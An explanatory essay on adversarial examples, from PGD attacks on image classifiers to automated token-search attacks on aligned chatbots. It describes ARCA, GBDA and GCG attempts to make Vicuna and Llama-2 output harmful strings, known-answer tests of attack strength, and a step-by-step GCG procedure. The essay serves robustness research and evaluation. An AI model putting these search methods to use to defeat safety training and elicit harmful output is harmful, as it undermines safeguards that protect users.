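# Adversarial examples as a test of large language models: why they are hard to find, and what elicitation and fuzzing reveal about hidden behaviour

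## Adversarial examples in image classifiers and what they test

An adversarial example is an input, found by computational search, that makes a machine-learning model behave in a chosen or unwanted way. The best-known cases are photographs. A program changes the pixels of a dog picture too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly now labels it a frog with high confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013 and use it as a test. They search for such inputs and treat success or failure as evidence about how badly a model can behave, or about what it has learned. The test works fairly well on images but is much harder to run and interpret on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

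### Models, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 input numbers. A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The numbers computed at the internal layers for a given input are called activations.

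Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight increases slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times.

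The same calculus works on the input. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on what adversarial examples imply for AI safety, Zack M. Davis (2024) points out that the property that makes networks trainable also makes them vulnerable to this attack. The attacker needs white-box access, which means access to the weights, activations and gradients as well as the outputs.

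A language model has most of the same parts as an image classifier. It reads text as tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list that often has tens of thousands of entries, and returns a probability for each possible next token. It first replaces every token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and after that it has layers, activations and gradients like any other network. But while a pixel can get brighter by one part in 255, a token can only be replaced by another token from the list, and none is that small a step from "dog" towards "cat".

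### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both an attack and a defence on it. The attacker takes an image x with correct label y and fixes a set S of permitted changes. Usually S is a box: no input number may move by more than some limit ε. The search then repeats one update:

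xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the input, α for the step size and Π for the projection.

1. Start from a random point inside the box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input number.
3. Keep only the signs. Raise each input with a positive gradient by α and lower each input with a negative one by α.
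4. Project: move any input that has left the box back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step until the label flips or the loss stops rising.

Mądry and colleagues ran this search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale and steps of 2. A pixel value that starts at its original level and moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection holds it there. The search is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.

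A linear model shows why such small limits are enough. Let the score be the sum of wᵢxᵢ over 150,528 inputs, with every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01 and every input between 0 and 1. Now change each input by 1/255, a single brightness level. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every contribution adds up:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

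√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "frog" against "dog". The aligned change turns even odds into roughly 365 to 1, while the random change leaves them even. Real networks are nonlinear, so the best direction shifts as the input changes and PGD has to recompute the gradient at every step. The arithmetic still carries over well enough to explain why a model can pass any amount of testing with faint random noise and yet fail completely when a search picks changes of the same strength.

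### Measurement or diagnosis

People draw two different conclusions from a successful search. The first is a measurement of worst-case performance. Accuracy on ordinary test images measures the average case, while a search inside S measures the worst case, or at least the worst the search could find. The worst case matters when an opponent chooses the inputs, as in malware detection. Davis argues that it also matters when another powerful optimiser optimises for the model's output. A function that rates actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs is unsafe as a guide for an enormous search over unnatural ones, because the search will tend to find the function's mistakes.

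The other conclusion is that the network has learned a different category from the human one, and that the two happen to agree on ordinary photographs. This is a much stronger claim, and whether it is true depends on why adversarial examples exist.

A 2018 exchange that Davis quotes shows why this matters for AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had a plan for making advanced AI safe with machine-learning methods broadly like the existing ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, named the robustness of such methods as one of their two critical disagreements. He expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but break the intended labelling. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power," he wrote, at least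 in any physically available amount. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right, and that with enough of both, training on adversarial examples would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

So part of the disagreement can be tested by observing whether the squiggles go away as networks, data and training methods improve. Much of the relevant evidence comes from images.

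### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced much of the vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image, meaning the one that minimises y·f(x + δ). A useful feature that fails under attack is a non-robust feature. The linear score above could be an example, since a faint pattern across 150,528 inputs may predict the label well and still flip when every input moves by one brightness level. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness,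 so it does not discourage a network from using such patterns.

In their main experiment, the researchers chose another category for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that category, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered until the classifier labelled it a cat, then relabelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks full of wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. When the researchers chose the new categories at random, the network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

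The perturbation might add faint visible traces of a cat, and Gabriel Goh measured a small leak of that kind. The second version of the experiment addresses this by choosing the new category by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, is relabelled as a cat. Visible features now consistently indicate the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the real test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the second. These results would be hard to get if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

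The account also explains why an adversarial example computed for one network often fools another, since independently trained networks pick up the same fragile patterns. Davis takes this as evidence against plain overfitting, because overfitted networks, like hastily written programs, would not be expected to share the same bug.

The relabelling experiment establishes that some adversarial perturbations carry real predictive information for supervised classifiers, meaning networks trained on labelled examples, but not what share of them do. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, and that a new network trained on these learns nothing that generalises. In a later reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, they listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had never intended to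 make. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns extracted from supervised classifiers should count as useful features at all.

This result only partly supports the diagnosis. The network has learned something other than the human category, but it did so from true regularities in the data, so its errors are not just random flaws left by poor optimisation.

### Errors that geometry puts nearby

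Randomly placed errors can also produce adversarial examples if there are enough dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced photographs with a problem whose correct answers are known. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the network has to classify each point by sphere. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD that stayed on the sphere still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error PGD found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere lay 1.25 apart.

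A simpler network in the same work shows how this can happen. Its score reduces to the sum of αᵢzᵢ² minus 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the αᵢ are 500 learned coefficients. Its boundary is therefore an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly exactly when each αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million samples, yet most coefficients were outside this interval. (The count is 325 of the 500 in the text and 394 in a figure caption.) A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the errors in the coefficients average out and the network classifies the point correctly. A search can move the point along the badly fitted axes, so that the errors no longer average out and the network misclassifies it.

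Two follow-ups bear directly on the 2018 exchange. In the first, the simple network had an unlimited supply of fresh training points and reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. In the second, the researchers started the network from a perfect solution and let training continue. The average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again, so the ordinary training objective did not prevent adversarial examples by itself.

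Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any model on this task misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10, and cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

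The theorem covers only spheres, so it suggests a possible cause of adversarial examples in photographs but doesn't establish it. Still, it weakens the inference that a network has learned the wrong concept if it makes errors close to a given input, because even a nearly perfect classifier of spheres has errors close to almost every point. Davis judges the network in the same experiment more harshly, arguing that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point has length 1 or 1.3, while the network never learns that simple rule.

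### Training against the search

If PGD finds the errors, training can include them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a game with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images with their original, correct labels. This procedure is called adversarial training, and its success depends considerably on the quality of the inner search. Networks trained against a one-step attack with a large perturbation limit learned to resist that attack but stayed defenceless against PGD.

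On CIFAR-10, their best network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reaches 95.2% on ordinary images, so the gain in robustness came with lower ordinary accuracy. Under adversarial training, small networks that could learn the normal task assigned every image to one category, while larger networks did steadily better. This fits Christiano's guess about capacity, but the work was already public when he made it, so it hardly counts as a successful prediction.

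Davis describes an attack on an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. The search uses its perturbation budget for changes a person would call meaningful, such as erasing part of a 9's loop so that the digit reads as a 4 or a 7. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the idea on people. They computed perturbations of animal photographs using ordinary and adversarially trained networks, showed each picture to online participants for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine animal categories it belonged to. They measured the size of each perturbation by its ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and tested norms up to 30.

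Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations of norm 30 from a network trained to resist perturbations of norm 3 led people to choose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the search aimed at a specific category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target animal at the same norm had no effect. So the trained network can be used to find directions in which small changes alter what people see, and random or naive changes of the same size miss these directions.

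A norm of 30, spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, changes each input by about 20 brightness levels, some twenty times the change in the linear example. That is far from imperceptible in the original sense, but it is still small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, which is about 130 by Davis's figure. Disrupting people took roughly twice the perturbation needed to disrupt a second network of the same type by the same amount. Adversarial examples lie in that gap, where a change is large enough to disrupt the network but too small to do the same to a person.

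Davis tentatively concludes that non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, and that better, perhaps more expensive, training may be able to remove them. A commenter on the essay was unconvinced and thought adversarial training only treats symptoms. In this view, adversarial training needs correct labels and a list of what the attacker may do. For images, both come from the assumption that anything close enough to a labelled picture has the same label. For an AI system that searches over possible actions in the world, nobody can write that list, and asking people to label arbitrary situations is slow and may run into adversarial examples in human judgement, which the Gaziv result hints at.

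That objection seems right about the limits of the method, but it does not refute Davis's narrower claim. Within a fixed set of changes, adversarial training does appear to move a network's boundaries towards the human ones, though how far is an empirical question.

### Where image robustness stands

Image classifiers have become more robust, but slowly. Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks at the limit Mądry and colleagues had used, 8/255 per input. A standard network had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. One of the most robust networks reached 71.07% robust accuracy, well above the 45.8% from 2017, even though the newer figure comes from a combination of several strong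 attacks. Nearly three in ten images still fail after more than a decade of work, on a task with tiny images and only ten categories.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each category, they collect images to which a network assigns more than 90% probability, by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident. Then they estimate how many dimensions the collection fills. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it fills about 3,060 of the 3,072 available, while natural photographs of one category fill only 10 to 20, depending on the estimator. A set that fills nearly every dimension lies close to every point in the space, so any dog picture is near an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across the 18 networks, lower dimension was associated with higher robust accuracy. The dimension was about 250 for the most robust networks,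 and in a few of their categories the images generated from noise began to look like recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

The comparison supports the diagnosis, but somewhat less strongly than it appears to. People would also recognise a cat photograph with faint noise added in any direction, so the full set of images that people call cats has far more than 20 dimensions. And a search that starts from random noise and stops after a short distance returns images that are still mostly noise, which is why they fill the space. Dimension and fragility may therefore be correlated partly because they measure the same thing. The noise images are harder to explain away. An ordinary classifier confidently labels as "cat" a vast number of pictures in which nobody would see one, and the best adversarially trained networks have reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

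The evidence on the 2018 disagreement is split. Larger networks and better training have removed a large share of the squiggles, as Christiano expected, but nobody has removed them all, even in this small and heavily studied case.

### What makes the test informative

People agree that a dog picture with every pixel changed by a few brightness levels is still a dog picture, so a search can try millions of altered images without asking anyone to judge them. Davis notes that a program can't check by itself whether an image is adversarial. It can only raise the loss, and people call the result adversarial because it looks normal to them. The Gaziv experiment shows the limit of relying on the original label, because once most people answer "cat" for an altered picture, a network that does the same has made no mistake.

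Agreement on the correct answer depends on a bound on how much the image can change. Without a bound, the test is trivial. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which defeats every possible classifier. The usual bounds only roughly approximate what people notice, but they are explicit, and two laboratories that use the same bound can compare results. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent bound for text.

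The test also needs a search that reliably finds errors when they exist. Anyone can verify a success by running the network on the input, but a failure is weak evidence of robustness if the search is weak. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, but they noted that errors might still exist. Measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. For images, the behaviour of PGD gives failures some weight. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same picture, and the runs ended at different places with very similar losses, which suggests that gradient methods could not reach a much worse input. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking proposed defences, says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that there is "basically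 exactly one way" to generate adversarial examples for images, gradient descent, so it is fairly clear how to evaluate a new defence. For language models in 2023 there was no such method, and the best automated text attacks missed inputs that researchers already knew to exist.

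## An experiment with known answers: attacks that missed inputs known to exist

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, attacked chatbots with automated text searches. The attacks mostly failed, so the researchers built a test to find out whether the searches were the reason. Their targets were aligned models, which in this literature means models that developers have trained further to be helpful and to avoid harmful replies. The searches looked for inputs that would make these models produce toxic text. Any input that worked would count, including gibberish, because the researchers wanted to measure worst-case behaviour rather than imitate a realistic attacker.

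### Two attacks on three models

Carlini and colleagues tested two existing white-box attacks on three models. ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), replaces one token at a time and uses gradients to shortlist the replacements. GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), searches over probabilities for tokens instead of the tokens themselves. The models were OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), Meta's larger LLaMA, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned as a well-behaved chatbot and the only one of the three with any alignment training.

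Each trial combined a harmless conversation between a user and an assistant with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attack could choose 30 tokens, and it succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. The search optimized only for replies that began with the phrase, because a single run of the model gives the probability that a reply will begin this way, whereas scoring a whole reply requires generating it token by token. The researchers found that a model that starts a reply with harmful text tends to continue with it.

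The chat format made this harder than the task Jones and colleagues had designed ARCA for. In that task, the attack controlled every token up to the output, so it could write the first half of a phrase and leave the model to finish it. For the target "Rick Scott", for example, ARCA found the prompt "Florida governor". A chat application puts the earlier conversation before the user's message and a marker that opens the assistant's turn after it, and the attacker can't edit either. Because the marker separates the attacker's tokens from the output, the model is most likely to write an ordinary reply to the user instead of finishing the phrase.

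Carlini and colleagues placed the attacker's 30 tokens either before the user's question or after it, and measured these success rates:

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The LLaMA row makes it doubtful that the Vicuna row shows alignment training works. When the attacker's text came after the question, ARCA succeeded in 61% of cases on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, and the fine-tuning could explain the difference. But when the text came before the question, farther from the model's reply, ARCA succeeded in only 2% of cases on LLaMA, which had no training to refuse.

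Carlini and colleagues say that low success rates are unsurprising, because ARCA succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 even when it controlled every token before the output. Their own GPT-2 rates are well above 40%, though, and the two experiments are hard to compare. Jones and colleagues used prompts of two to eight tokens and required the exact phrase as the completion, while Carlini and colleagues allowed 30 tokens and accepted the phrase anywhere. Carlini and colleagues also counted a handful of cases in which the model produced the phrase and then took it back, once by adding that it was kidding.

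### A robust model or a weak attack

The low attack success rates on Vicuna may mean that Vicuna is robust, or that ARCA and GBDA are too weak to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. Running the same attacks more times can't settle which, because we would expect more failures in either case.

Research on image classifiers had already run into the problem. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and the failed attack to its proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding a mistake in it, without having to show that the theorem is false. To look for the mistake, they plant adversarial examples in the defended classifier and check whether the attack finds them:

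1. Take a test image and sample many altered copies, some well inside the region of permitted changes and some on its boundary.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the inner copies from the boundary copies without a single error.
3. Run the original attack on the modified classifier, starting from the test image. Every boundary copy is now a valid adversarial example, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak.

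The researchers applied this test to 13 published defences, and the original attack failed it in 11 cases. One of these attacks found a planted example only 4% of the time because its code had let part of the network change while the attack was running. After the researchers fixed this and gave the attack more steps, the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less. An attack has to pass such a test to be credible, but passing doesn't prove that the evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed, one of them because the attack worked but its users had pointed it at the wrong labels.

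In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used exhaustive search to establish which images were vulnerable. Because no program can try every small change to an image, they searched a slice of one to six dimensions with a grid, then ran the gradient attack inside the same slice. On an undefended classifier, projected gradient descent with ten or more restarts found an adversarial example for every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On a classifier whose defence was known to spoil the gradients, a single run found adversarial examples for 63% of the vulnerable images, and twenty restarts found them for 91%. The grid found them for 95%, so the defence had hidden some of the errors from gradient search without removing them.

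### Building the test cases

Carlini and colleagues carried this design over to text. They needed outputs that GPT-2 could produce but almost never did, each with at least one prompt that was sure to work. Choosing a strange output first and then hunting for a prompt might have taken for ever, so they worked backwards:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack".
2. Put a great many different token strings in front of it and record what GPT-2 produces next each time.
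3. Look for pieces of text after which the output is nearly always the same but occasionally differs.
4. Make the rarest output the target, and give the attack the job of finding any string that produces it.

After "Barack", GPT-2's next token is nearly always "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. The test makes the closing bracket the target and keeps "Barack" fixed. The attack passes if it finds any opening that makes GPT-2 write a closing bracket after "Barack", even one unlike the opening the researchers found. As in the chat experiment, fixed text separates the attacker's tokens from the output.

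The researchers set the target's prevalence, meaning how often it follows the fixed text, at one in a million. They built eight sets of tests, varying the target's length and the number of tokens the attacker controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20), and averaged the results.

These numbers are small compared with the space of possible prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the number of strings grows as a power of the length:

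50,257² ≈ 2.5 billion strings of two tokens

50,257³⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴¹ strings of thirty tokens

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, judge brute force impractical for anything longer than one token in a modern model, whose vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens. When there were too many strings to test them all, Carlini and colleagues tried a million random ones. This works because even a tiny fraction of the possible strings can contain many solutions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if one string in a million produces the target, then about 2,500 two-token strings do, and about 10⁸⁸ twenty-token strings.

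### What the attacks found

The researchers also ran each attack with two, five and ten times as many tokens as the test case called for. These are the pass rates:

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

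Brute force scores 100% by construction, since every test case was chosen because random sampling had already found a solution. A fairer comparison is a new sample of a million random strings. If one string in a million is a solution, such a sample contains at least one with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. That is more than five times ARCA's pass rate with the original number of tokens and twice its rate with ten times as many. This comparison ignores the computation required. Running a model a million times for each test case takes so much that Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2. Still, a method that follows gradients should do much better than random guessing, and ARCA found no solution for most of these targets.

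Jones and colleagues had worried that some targets in their own experiments might be unreachable, since no attack can succeed if no prompt produces the phrase. They therefore also reported success rates over only the targets that some run of some attack had reached. By this measure, ARCA succeeded on 58% of three-token phrases on GPT-2 and GBDA on 4%. These rates overstate the attacks' success because they exclude any target that all the attacks missed, even if a prompt for it exists. The brute-force tests avoid this bias by finding solutions without using the attacks.

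### How much a failed attack counts for

A short calculation shows what pass rates like these do to a claim of robustness. Suppose that an attack finds a harmful input with probability s when one exists, and never when none does. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that an input exists or not should, after the attack fails, put the probability that none exists at

1 / (1 + (1 − s)) = 1 / (2 − s)

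Setting s to ARCA's 11.1% gives 53%, and setting it to the 30.6% ARCA reached on ten times as many tokens gives 59%. An attack that passed 99% of known-answer tests would give 99%. If ARCA is as weak on Vicuna as it was on these tests, its failure to elicit a particular toxic phrase is very weak evidence that no input produces it.

That condition is the weakest part of the argument. Carlini and colleagues reason that GPT-2 is easier to attack than an aligned model, so an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on an aligned model. But ARCA had drawn toxic phrases from GPT-2 in 67% to 84% of cases, and it passed only 11.1% of the known-answer tests on the same model. The tests must have been much harder than eliciting toxic phrases, partly because they allowed fewer tokens. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a test can be too easy, or so hard that even a good attack fails it. They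 recommend starting with a very hard version and relaxing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. By that standard, ARCA has failed if it never reaches that point. Carlini and colleagues fixed the prevalence at one in a million. Whether that is the right difficulty depends on how rare toxic replies are in Vicuna, which the experiment did not measure.

So the 11.1% is not a good estimate of how often ARCA misses harmful inputs in chatbots. But the experiment does show that ARCA and GBDA can miss inputs that exist, and that they do so most of the time when the output is rare. This removes most of the support that the Vicuna figures gave to a claim of robustness.

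The experiment doesn't show whether harmful inputs exist. The targets were harmless, and GPT-2 had no alignment training that might have made some outputs unreachable. In principle, fine-tuning could remove toxic replies altogether instead of making them rare. Later in 2023, *What's the Magic Word?* used control theory to study which next tokens a short prompt can produce. Prompts of four tokens or fewer turned some of a model's least likely next tokens into its most likely one. A low probability under ordinary prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that an output is out of reach, though steering a single token is much easier than getting a chatbot to comply with a harmful request.

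### The conjecture and the attack that followed

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might bring out harmful output from an otherwise aligned model. Current attacks had missed solutions known to exist on GPT-2, and attacks using altered images, which are continuous inputs, had easily succeeded against a different set of models, chatbots that accept images as well as text. Only the image result is positive evidence for the conjecture, because the GPT-2 test merely removes a reason to doubt it. The conjecture could still have turned out false, because a continuous input that works may have no counterpart made of tokens.

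Confirmation came almost at once, in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that considers replacements at all positions before making each change. One experiment tried to make a model output an exact harmful string. The target strings averaged 16 tokens, and the attack could choose 20 input tokens. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and on 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chatbot with its own safety training.

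Part of the increase over ARCA's 6–8% could come from the set-up, because the attack now generated the whole user message and no earlier conversation came before it. The new experiment allows a cleaner comparison between methods. On the same strings and with the same number of tokens, an older method called AutoPrompt scored 25% on Vicuna, and GBDA scored zero.

GCG's successes also provide the known-answer test that was missing in June. Researchers now knew that 20-token prompts could make an aligned chatbot produce each of 88 harmful strings, and GBDA had found none of these prompts. This test closes the two main gaps in the GPT-2 experiment, which used neither harmful targets nor an aligned model. GBDA, at least, had failed because it was too weak. In a later talk, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini describes the same sequence of failed attacks, brute-force test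 and stronger attack, and concludes that the models are not adversarially aligned.

GCG failed to get 43% of the strings from Llama-2, and the reason is again ambiguous. Llama-2 may be unable to produce those strings after any 20-token prompt, or GCG may have missed prompts that work. Carlini and colleagues asked that future attacks at least pass their tests before anyone relied on the attacks' failures, and that request applies to GCG as much as to ARCA.

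### A harder test with more information

Skapars and colleagues later ran GCG and ARCA on a different known-answer test. They fed a string of random tokens to a small language model, recorded the output, and used each method to try to recover the exact input. This test is stricter than the one from 2023 because only the original string counts, but the search has much more information to guide it. It can compare the model's probabilities for all 50,257 possible next tokens with the recorded ones, and a nearly correct guess can produce similar probabilities. In the test with the closing bracket, the search is guided only by the probability of one very unlikely token.

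Their own method, SODA, recovered 79.5% of inputs of one to ten tokens from a model with 33 million parameters. The best earlier method recovered about a quarter as many, although the researchers had given GCG and ARCA similar amounts of computing time. So even with a far more informative signal, GCG missed at least four in five inputs. On the smallest GPT-2, SODA's recovery rate fell from 93.7% for five-token inputs to 29.4% for seven-token inputs and 0.2% for ten-token inputs.

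SODA's success depended heavily on how much information it had about the model's output. It recovered 99.9% of inputs shorter than four tokens when it had the complete probabilities for a single output token, but only 0.7% when it knew just which token the model had produced. Much of that drop is unavoidable, because many inputs lead to the same next token and can't be distinguished by that token alone. A search for harmful text doesn't face that problem, since any input that works will do, but it usually lacks the full probabilities too, because nobody has recorded them for a harmful reply that the model has never given.

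GCG therefore proved the conjecture, but it did not make searching for attacks as dependable for text as it is for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe optimisation over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search in *Position*, a critical review of the field that Carlini co-wrote. They point out that attacks written by people still beat automated ones at finding worst-case inputs for language models, whereas automated attacks had outperformed people on image classifiers. So an evaluator who wants to know how badly a language model can behave depends partly on the skill of the people attacking it, and no brute-force test can measure that skill in advance.

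## Searching over tokens with gradients, and why results vary from run to run

GCG and several earlier searches rely on the same quick estimate of how the loss would change if one token replaced another. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to fool classifiers that read text one character at a time, and six years later Zou and colleagues used it on chatbots. The estimate is quick to compute but often badly wrong, so the search compensates with random trials, and two runs of the same attack can produce different results.

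### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose someone wants a prompt that makes a language model output "marzipan" as its next word, and that "marzipan" is a single token. As for a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which is 13.8 when the probability is one in a million and 0.7 when it is one in two. The search can change any token in the prompt to try to lower the loss.

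A token has no gradient of its own, but its embedding does. One forward pass through the model gives the loss. One backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b at that position is

change in loss ≈ (E(b) − E(a)) · g

where E(a) and E(b) are the two embeddings and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate in this form for a quite different purpose, altering a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from it. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote it with one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the current character, which comes to the same thing.

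With a vocabulary of 50,257, a 20-token prompt has 20 × 50,256 possible single-token swaps, or about a million. Testing them all would take about a million runs of the model, while the gradient estimate covers them all with one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication.

HotFlip used the estimate to raise a loss instead of lowering one, because the aim was a wrong label. It attacked a network that sorted news stories into four topics. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the network's label for a story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When the search could change up to a tenth of the characters, it made the network give a false label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

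Adversarial examples were much harder to find by changing whole words, because this often changes the meaning of the text, whereas changing a letter usually doesn't. If "good" becomes "bad", a classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only swaps between similar words of the same part of speech, and found adversarial examples for just 2% of the film reviews that their classifier had got right.

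### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues suspect that this concern with meaning partly explains why nobody had built their attack earlier. Someone who wants to show that a classifier is broken can't use junk text, since junk has no correct label. With a chatbot, the attacker cares about the reply, and the prompt can be gibberish. (Whether such a prompt should count as an adversarial example is a separate matter.) GCG therefore puts no limit on meaning. For the marzipan target it would work like this:

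1. Start from an arbitrary prompt with a fixed number of tokens.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the loss and the gradient at every position.
3. At each position, use the estimate to shortlist the tokens with the largest predicted drop in loss.
4. Draw a random batch of candidate prompts from the shortlists, each with one token changed.
5. Run the model on every candidate to get its true loss.
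6. Keep the candidate with the lowest true loss and return to the second step.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), which examines what such prompts are made of, describes the procedure in much the same way. The search uses the gradient only to propose swaps, then chooses between them by computing the true loss.

None of these techniques was new in 2023. AutoPrompt, an older method, also shortlists by gradient and checks the true loss, but it tries all its candidates at one position chosen in advance, while GCG spreads them over all positions. With the same number of candidates per step, that change alone raised success at producing exact strings from 25% to 88% on Vicuna and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2. How much better one search looks than another depends a good deal on what counts as success. When Zou and colleagues instead counted any reply that tried to comply with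 a harmful request, AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of requests on Vicuna and GCG on 99%.

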